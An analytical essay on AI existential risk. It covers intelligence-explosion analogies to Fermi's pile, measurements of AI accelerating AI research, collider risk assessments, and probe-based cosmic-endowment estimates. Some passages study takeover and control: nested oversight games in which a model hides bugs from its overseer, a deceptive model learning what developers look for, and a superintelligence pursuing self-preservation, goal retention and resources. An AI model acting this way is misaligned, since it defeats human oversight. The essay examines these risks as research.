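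Karnofsky thought the number of future lives was guesswork, and doubted that creating a life is like saving one. But even when he accepted the number for the sake of argument, he saw little sense in a sharp line between catastrophes and extinction. The growth of the past few centuries was brief and poorly understood, he argued, and any unprecedented disaster might end it for good. Yudkowsky replied that humanity would probably reach the stars through something new, such as an intelligence explosion, and that preventing ordinary disasters does little to prepare for that. So even with the stakes granted, they disagreed about which dangers to work on, because they expected technology to develop differently.

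### What persuaded people

Histories of the field give the cosmic argument an important role. Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist and expected technology to produce a near-utopia. The second grew out of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that we should prioritize improving the far future. The third came from contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were more critical in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected that the dominant framework, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", does not represent what most people alive today believe. They thought it might even increase the danger, for instance by making extreme measures seem justified, and they wanted the field to become more diverse and democratic.

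These are fair descriptions of what the leading authors published. They are weaker evidence of what convinced everyone else, because people who worried about AI also had a much simpler argument. About seven billion people were alive in 2013, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved 70 million of them in expectation. At $5,000 a life, roughly what a very good malaria charity needs, that reduction would have been worth $350 billion. Even Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would have saved 70 people in expectation and been worth $350,000. A donor who thinks money can buy safety at these prices can justify giving without counting future generations or the settlement of other galaxies.

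*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who worry about AI usually give probabilities like 10%, 20% or 50%. If those estimates are even roughly right, the simple argument justifies a serious effort. Bostrom offered other reasons that do not depend on counting future people. Most people alive want humanity to continue, and we may owe it to our ancestors not to throw away what they left us. He also cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves our loyalty.

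The cosmic argument changes some priorities. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Someone who counts only people now alive has to disagree, since the first 99% of deaths far outnumber the last 1%. They would still want to prevent an AI disaster, but would rank it with a pandemic that was about as likely and as deadly. If the huge number of possible future people also counts, a danger that could kill everyone ranks far above one that would leave survivors.

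Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, is unusually detailed evidence about which arguments worked. By then he had decided that AI was an outstanding cause for the foundation, which had grown out of GiveWell. He recalled that when he first heard about AI risk in 2007, people pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. Most supporters of Yudkowsky's institute seemed to him to rely mainly on the claim that an "infinitesimal chance of success" would be enough, although the institute itself consistently opposed such reasoning. Matthews was therefore attacking an argument that some people did make.

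That argument did not persuade Karnofsky, who at first assumed that experts must have good reasons for ignoring the institute. In an exchange about what useful research might look like (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, suggested automatic "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought that some of the institute's work was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly had no particular reasons for dismissing the risk and had simply not thought much about it.

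He was then surprised by how well some AI researchers received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and by how weak he found the published criticisms. Progress in machine learning also made him less confident that tools would be easier to build than agents. By early 2015 he thought the risk was real. None of the changes he listed involved a higher estimate of the number of future people.

This is good evidence that a funder could come to support AI safety without accepting a tiny probability of success. It is weaker evidence on whether the cosmic stakes mattered to him, because a list of what changed someone's mind leaves out the reasons that stayed the same, and in 2012 Karnofsky had already called reducing extinction risk a promising cause. He was also explaining his decisions in public, several years later.

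Grant records can show who paid for what, and sometimes the funder's stated purpose, but they rarely show which of several good reasons was decisive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, wrote that philanthropy like his "is driven by a large number of judgment calls". A grant for AI safety makes sense whether the funder cares about seven billion living people or 10⁵² possible ones. A historian would learn more from cases where the two motives conflict, such as a choice between preventing a likely pandemic that would kill a billion people and preventing a much less likely one that would kill everybody.

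## Chain reactions and world-ending experiments: nuclear physics as a model for AI

Writers about AI looked to the nuclear physicists of the 1940s when considering how quickly a machine could become dangerous and how anyone could show beforehand that it was safe. Those physicists started a chain reaction in a rackets court in Chicago and had to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

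### The Chicago pile

When a uranium nucleus splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, a small difference in k has these results:

| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | Rate of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
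| 0.99 | 366 | Practically none | Halves every 69 generations |
| 1.0006 | 1,062 | 1,822 | Doubles every 1,156 generations |
| 1.1 | 13.8 million | 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ | Doubles every 7 generations |

The largest number in the table exceeds the number of atoms in any pile, so a real reaction would run out of fuel or blow itself apart long before reaching it.

A pile with k below 1 still multiplies neutrons. Uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit, which steadily adds new neutrons. If S new neutrons arrive in each generation, the total settles at S ÷ (1 − k), which is 10S when k is 0.9 and 100S when k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team saw this on 2 December 1942 as they drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of their pile in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, k rose to 1.0006, and the count kept climbing. The count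 doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Yudkowsky told this story in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Yudkowsky inferred that AI might also pass a threshold and then improve enormously, so slow progress before the threshold is no reason to expect slow progress after it. This supported his view that researchers should work out how to give a machine safe goals before anyone knows how to build a very capable one.

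Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used k for the return on intelligence that a machine reinvests in improving itself. In his account, if k is below 1, improvements become so much harder to find that progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. An intelligence explosion needs what he called a "prompt" k well above 1.

The word "prompt" refers to neutrons that emerge as soon as a nucleus splits. About 0.6% emerge later, when the fragments of split nuclei break down, and these late neutrons kept the Chicago pile under control. Without them the pile's k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they arrived. The neutron count took two minutes to double, over 1,156 generations, or about a tenth of a second per generation. Prompt neutrons in graphite complete a generation in roughly a thousandth of a second.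 If prompt neutrons alone had given the pile a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled about every second (Yudkowsky says every tenth of a second), and the 28-minute climb would have taken less than half a minute.

For AI, the slow improvements depend on building new chip factories, while the prompt ones are those a machine could make by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy, and pointed out that uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, whereas a capable machine might.

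The idea of a threshold carries over to AI, because any process that feeds on its own output can either fade or grow. But crossing the threshold causes no sudden change. If k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes, a pile with k at 1.0001 behaves almost exactly like one at 0.9999 for quite a while. A sudden leap requires k to be well above 1 and the delays between generations to be short, and Fermi's pile is not evidence that AI would meet either condition.

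### Hanson's objections

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length on the blog they shared. Hanson had already argued that machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year. He disputed the idea that one machine, starting from a single laboratory, could leave everyone else behind.

Hanson argued that economic growth had come from many innovations in different places. Farms, firms and cities bought, copied and adapted each other's methods, so a group that found a better one rarely kept the advantage for long. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and much else in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools that would help build better tools. The laboratory didn't take over the world, although its inventions spread widely.

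Hanson also objected to the way Yudkowsky reasoned. Abstractions such as recursive self-improvement are easy to invent, but it is much harder to know whether they identify what matters, so Hanson wanted to test them on familiar cases before applying them to the far future. Fermi had measured the neutron count as his team added each layer of the pile. Below the threshold, one divided by the count is proportional to 1 − k, so he could plot it and see where it would reach zero. In 2008 nobody had measured anything comparable for AI research, or even agreed on what to count.

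Yudkowsky replied that past growth was a poor guide because people had never been able to use its gains to build better brains. Farmers, scientists and computer engineers all worked with the same kind of neurons. An AI could use what it learned to run faster or think better, and then learn more. This is a good reason to expect k to be different for AI, but it doesn't establish how large k would be, since each further improvement might also be much harder to find. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking for formal models that historical evidence could refute, and he doubted that anyone could predict the moment of AI takeoff as Fermi had for his reactor.

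The two were partly arguing about different things, because growth can be widely shared and still run away. Suppose two similar AI laboratories share their advances. Each improvement at one leads to follow-up improvements worth 0.7 as much in the same laboratory and 0.4 as much in the other. Either laboratory on its own has a k of 0.7, so its progress would fade. Together they have a k of 1.1, so their progress would run away. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proves the general version for any number of laboratories. Hanson's point about sharing is therefore a reason to doubt that one machine would take over alone, but not that an intelligence explosion would happen.

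### Looking for k

There are now attempts to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The nearest thing to an estimate of k comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if laboratories added no more people or chips, and found that it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

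1. How fast algorithms improve, relative to growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. How much research effort grows (as a natural logarithm) when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
3. How many points AI gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. This is about 6.5.

So one extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models that were 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9% per point, and the product is 1 × (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5, or 0.56.

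This estimate is rough and depends heavily on the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues considered too high. They also thought the benefit per point was increasing. If the same 16 points had made staff twelve times as productive, the product would have been almost exactly 1. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, two of the economists involved wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

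One reason for doubt is that researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million tireless AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model gave opposite results on whether labour could substitute for computing power.

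METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more direct evidence that November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

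Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of AI progress to double. Training also depends on computing power, which was not growing any faster, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guessed ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff were reporting informally. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

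A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason step by step. In a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that this first acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about the same size. AI was not much help to researchers in 2024, so if AI assistance caused the second acceleration, it is odd that the first looks so similar.

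OpenAI then published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a rival account in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power waiting. In a nuclear pile, this would be like adding a store of neutrons all at once, which would make the neutron count jump whatever the value of k.

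Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability measures show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer output.

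These measurements answer part of Hanson's complaint by showing that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, which was only a forecast in 2008. But they mostly measure speed, which does not reveal whether k is above 1. In a pile, a k of 0.5 is enough to double the number of neutrons from a steady source. Burtsev argues that fast AI progress can likewise come from more money or chips, while a process that has just passed the threshold may look ordinary. He also finds that the time needed to develop each successor limits growth, much as the late neutrons did in Chicago. With a k of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least three and a half years to double, however much research a laboratory does.

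This matters for safety rules that depend on speed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help makes progress twice as fast as it ever was without it, and Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Such a rule can give people a reason to stop and check, but it doesn't measure how close they are to a reaction that would continue without more people or chips.

### Would the air catch fire?

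In the summer of 1942, a few months before the Chicago experiment, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found reasons to think this impossible.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Nitrogen nuclei have a large electric charge, so they repel each other strongly, and electrons moving near them radiate heavily. Where the physicists did not know how often nuclei would fuse, they chose assumptions that favored fusion. The losses were still greater than the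 gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out, like a pile with k below 1. They still ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory. The calculation itself did not produce a probability. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe later rejected the story and insisted that there had never been any chance at all.

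Forty years after that article, people worried about a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that would smash gold nuclei together. Frank Wilczek, who later took up the risks of AI, had added to the alarm with his reply to a letter in *Scientific American*. He dismissed the danger from black holes but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the possible disasters. They did the review in 1999 and published it in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 2000.

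The physicists considered three disaster scenarios. They found that gravity between the colliding particles would be far too weak to make a black hole. A collision might conceivably tip empty space into a state of lower energy, and the change would then spread at nearly the speed of light, but cosmic rays had been colliding with more energy than this for billions of years without triggering it. They had theoretical objections to the strangelet scenario and also cited the Moon as evidence against it. Because the Moon has no atmosphere, cosmic rays have struck its surface directly throughout its history without turning it into a strangelet.

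The evidence from the Moon is not quite decisive, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the ground at great speed and might break up, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Other physicists, at CERN, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see many more exploding stars than they do. From this, the physicists derived an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of disaster.

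In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent asked whether a risk bound of 1 in 50 million was low enough. In a population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve an ordinary experiment that could kill that many bystanders on average. The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit from astronomical evidence allowed 60,000, though Kent acknowledged that the group relied mainly on its theoretical arguments. His figures counted only people alive at the time.

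### Surviving proves less than it seems to

In a short 2005 paper in *Nature*, *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?*, Tegmark and Bostrom found another weakness. Some of the reassurance rested on the Earth's survival, but nobody could have observed anything else. Even if space collapsed every few million years on average, every surviving observer would look back on an unbroken past. This observation selection effect matters most for a disaster that leaves no witnesses, such as the collapse of empty space. It matters less for strangelets, since we could survive to see a star they had ruined.

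They avoided it by asking when observers should expect their planet to have formed. If disasters are common, observers will mostly evolve in places that became habitable early, before a disaster reached them. Suppose a disaster strikes any given place every 100 million years on average. A place that became habitable a billion years before ours would have been e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to last until observers evolved. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many planets already existed, so disasters cannot be that common.

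Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when planets formed to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. Natural collisions vastly outnumber those in any collider, so the danger from one machine must be much smaller still. Like the doomsday argument, this argument assumes that we are fairly typical observers. The assumption seems less troublesome here because it compares us with others at a similar stage, not with people who may never be born.

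### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg questioned what any very small calculated risk is worth. In *Probing the Improbable*, which they circulated in 2008 as CERN prepared to start its Large Hadron Collider, they pointed out that a safety argument gives the chance of disaster only if the argument is sound. If A means that it is sound and X is the disaster, then

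P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion risk of disaster, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about a hundred times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total.

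The flaw could be an arithmetic error, a model that omits something important, or a mistaken theory. Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, is an example of a model failing. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, recounts that the designers had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, and it was not. The same page points out that Fermi was also relying on there being no surprises. If some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew, nobody could have inserted the emergency cadmium in time.

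It helps to have several arguments that would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The Brookhaven reviewers had both theory and the Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment, which together were more reassuring than a more precise version of either argument would have been.

The formula alone gives no reason to think a risk is high. The one in ten thousand in the example is a guess about how likely disaster is if the argument fails, and the physicists' critics had no better way of estimating it than the physicists did. A physicist who thinks strangelets probably don't exist will put it much lower.

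The formula matters more for AI because every term in it is worse. Suppose a developer's tests imply a one in a million chance that a new system will cause a global disaster. If there is a 20% chance that the tests miss something important, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, the risk is about 1%, ten thousand times the developer's estimate. The 20% and the 5% are open to dispute, but their product would have to be thousands of times smaller for the developer's estimate to be believable.

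The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate the danger because they knew, at least approximately, how nitrogen and radiation behave at high temperatures, and they could overestimate it wherever they were unsure. AI developers also have some regularities to work from. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But developers have no comparably reliable theory for predicting what the model will try to do with that strength. It is also unclear which assumptions would be cautious, because an extra safeguard reduces the danger from an honest model's mistakes but might teach a deceptive model what its developers are looking for.

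For billions of years before the collider was built, cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions, but AI has no such natural precedent. The closest equivalent would be machines built by other civilisations, and our failure to detect signals from space is poor evidence about such machines.

One principle does carry over to AI, which is that people who might endanger everyone should examine the danger first. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Where are the aliens?* (2018), Sandberg explained why this applies to some fields more than others. Most research that goes wrong does local damage, so a mistake is bad but tolerable. He wanted more care with anything that can copy itself, including organisms, computer viruses and AI.

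### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three MIT colleagues, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, tried to supply some of the missing calculation. They proposed that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI as capable as people ends with humans losing control of the Earth.

Their calculation concerns a plan in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. They treated each step as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. In a fair game, a player 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven. They had language models play four games and measured how the results changed with the models' general ability. The games included a debate and a contest in which one model hides a flaw in computer code and the other looks for it.

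A made-up case shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage and the final AI is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Overseeing it directly works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points each, each step is more likely to succeed, but there are more chances to fail, and all four succeed only 52% of the time.

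For a 400-point gap, Tegmark and his colleagues found that the best version of the plan would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. The chances were worse for larger gaps. Tegmark then put his own estimate of the Compton constant above 90%.

That figure depends on assumptions beyond the game results: that a single score captures general ability, that trends among today's models continue to superintelligence, that success at spotting a bug or winning a debate resembles success at keeping control, and that no other safeguards help the overseers. Most importantly, a failure of oversight leads to disaster only if the stronger AI has harmful goals, and in the games, one player is assigned such goals from the start. So the paper is useful evidence that this plan should not be the only protection, but much weaker evidence about how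 likely a disaster is.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula applies to alarming calculations as well as comforting ones. Someone who gives Tegmark's reasoning a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it is unsound, should estimate the overall risk at about 50%. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is unsound, should estimate about 10%.

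## The reachable universe as the prize: light cones, probes and a superintelligence's goals

Tegmark's Compton constant concerns control of the Earth, but earlier writers often described a much larger loss. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a paperclip machine converts space as well as the Earth, and Grace wrote in 2010 about AI explosions that eat the light cone. On this view, the goals of the first superintelligence might determine what happens to everything that anyone on Earth could ever affect.

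The prize is the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carries it out of range. Yudkowsky (2017) described it in *Cosmic endowment* as everything "potentially available to be transformed into life and fun". The term "future light cone" slightly overstates it, because only light can reach the cone's edge. To take the endowment, an AI would need probes that could cross the space between galaxies, and it would have to want what is there.

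### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out whether the journey is possible. They used exploratory engineering, which considers machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows and later engineers could plausibly make. Checking a design against the laws of physics is fairly easy, but telling whether anyone could ever build it is much harder, so they relied on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, which would give them self-copying machines and artificial minds. The second is that they will also be able to automate any task, so even a huge project would need only time, energy and machines that build more machines.

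A probe in their design consists of a replicator, which copies itself on arrival, and a rocket to slow it down. The heaviest replicator they considered was a 500-tonne design from 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself. At the other extreme, a bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram. Their guide was the acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, but a replicator on an asteroid would also need arms and an AI, so they allowed it 30 grams. Storing its instructions would not be a problem, since three grams of DNA could hold as much data as the whole world could store in 2007.

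A fixed launcher near the Sun would give the probes their speed, so they need fuel only for stopping. Even that is expensive. If *v* is the launch speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust on the same scale, a probe that must deliver a mass *m* has to start with a mass of

*m* × exp[artanh(*v*) ÷ *u*].

For a fusion rocket, *u* is 0.0843. Stopping from 80% of the speed of light then takes exp(1.0986 ÷ 0.0843), or about 450,000 times the mass of the replicator, which comes to nearly 14 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg rounded this up to 15. They considered three kinds of rocket:

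| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Present distance of the furthest targets, in light years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Sunlight needed for all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

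The six hours in the title refers to the most energy-intensive case. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so 1.5 billion of them need about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that collectors turn a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into useful power, and that half of this ends up in the probes. At the resulting 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, supplying the total takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

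To build the collectors, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. On their assumptions, each square kilometre of panels would supply enough energy in five years to put material for nearly 700 more into orbit. Dismantling the whole planet would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four. The six hours would therefore come after three decades of construction and before journeys of up to billions of years.

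Armstrong and Sandberg proposed sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy, whereas earlier writers on space travel had usually imagined colonists hopping from one star to the next. Direct launches are feasible because a distant galaxy takes hardly any more energy to reach than a near one, only more time. Two or three generations of probes could then reach every accessible star. Their main aim was to sharpen the Fermi paradox, since aliens in millions of other galaxies could have reached us in the same way.

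They thought their weakest assumptions were about dust and rocket efficiency. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. They estimated that one probe in 31 would survive the longest journeys, so they allowed 40 for each of the furthest galaxies. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 10¹⁵. They wrote that even leaving the Local Group, our small cluster of galaxies, would be problematic in that case, but by their own formula about 85% of the probes would still reach the Virgo cluster. However, they assumed that a probe can fold into a needle with a cross-section of one square centimetre. A probe with ten times that cross-section would suffer as many collisions as the thin one would in ten times as much dust.

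For the fission rocket they assumed 90% of the theoretical efficiency, and admitted that this might be the least cautious part of the design. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 35, but the launches would still need only two days of sunlight. With 500-tonne replicators, the six hours would grow to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey. So their conclusion that energy is not the obstacle is hard to overturn. It is much less certain that a 30-gram object can start an industry on an asteroid after millions of years in space. An acorn is weak evidence that it can, because an acorn needs soil and rain.

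### From stars to lives

A year later Bostrom used these distances in *Superintelligence*, in a box on the size of the cosmic endowment. He wrote that probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at 50% of the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%. These figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars.

Bostrom began with biological people. If a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, the total is 2 × 10¹⁹ × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or 2 × 10³⁵ lives of a century each. He gave this as 10³⁵. Rotating space habitats could hold far more people than planets, and he thought they might raise the total to 10⁴³. Simulated minds gave the largest figure:

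| Quantity | Bostrom's figure | Unrounded result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars within reach at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ | |
| Operations per second from one star's power | 10⁴⁷ | |
| Operations per second from all the stars | 10⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds | |
| Operations in total | 10⁸⁵ | 2 × 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations for one life, at 10¹⁸ a second for a century | 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
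| Lives | 10⁵⁸ | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |

The multiplication is right to within a factor of two, but the figure of 10⁴⁷ operations per second is doubtful. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a star like the Sun could power 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. Bostrom was therefore assuming computers that work close to the theoretical limit and erase only one bit per operation. In 2003 he had rejected Ćirković's lower bound for relying on such efficiency and had used 10⁴² operations per second. With his 2003 figures for stars and minds, the calculation in the box would give about 6 × 10⁵³ lives.

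Yudkowsky kept the more cautious figure of 10⁴². His page on the explainer site Arbital gives a total of 10⁵⁴ years of good human life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, but an arithmetic error makes this ten times too small. Bostrom called even 10⁵⁸ a lower bound, partly because a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković thought waiting could multiply the available computation by 10³⁰.

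These calculations assume that no aliens are in the way. Bostrom states this assumption in the book, and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) states it too. If Hanson's later model is right and fast-moving aliens are already on their way, our share is smaller. If we could expand only one billion light years before meeting them, instead of 13.3 billion, the volume would be about 2,400 times smaller, and the estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives would fall to about 4 × 10⁵⁴.

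Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that Bostrom's totals describe how many people could exist, not how many to expect. Newberry's own, admittedly speculative estimate of the expected number was about 10³⁰. The exact number of lives hardly matters to an argument about a machine's goals, though, as long as far more matter and energy lie outside the Solar System than inside it.

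### If dark energy is weakening

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the density of dark energy, the energy of empty space that speeds up the expansion of the universe, never changes. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team reported that its map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, combined with other observations, fits a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The strength of the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included. Physicists usually want five before they call something a discovery.

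The effect on the reachable region depends on how dark energy behaves in the future, which observations of the past cannot settle. If its density kept falling forever by about 3% each time the universe grew by 10%, the event horizon would be at about 19 billion light years instead of 16. The volume inside would be about 60% larger, which is negligible in a calculation with 58 powers of ten. If dark energy faded away completely, the expansion would slow down, there would be no event horizon, and a civilisation could eventually reach any galaxy. The DESI results therefore make the region's boundary less certain than writers assumed in 2013, but they don't yet establish a new size for it.

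### Why a machine would want galaxies

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, because thinking and acting both take matter and energy. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists these aims as preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom thought that almost any final goal would lead a superintelligence with no rivals to send out probes in all directions.

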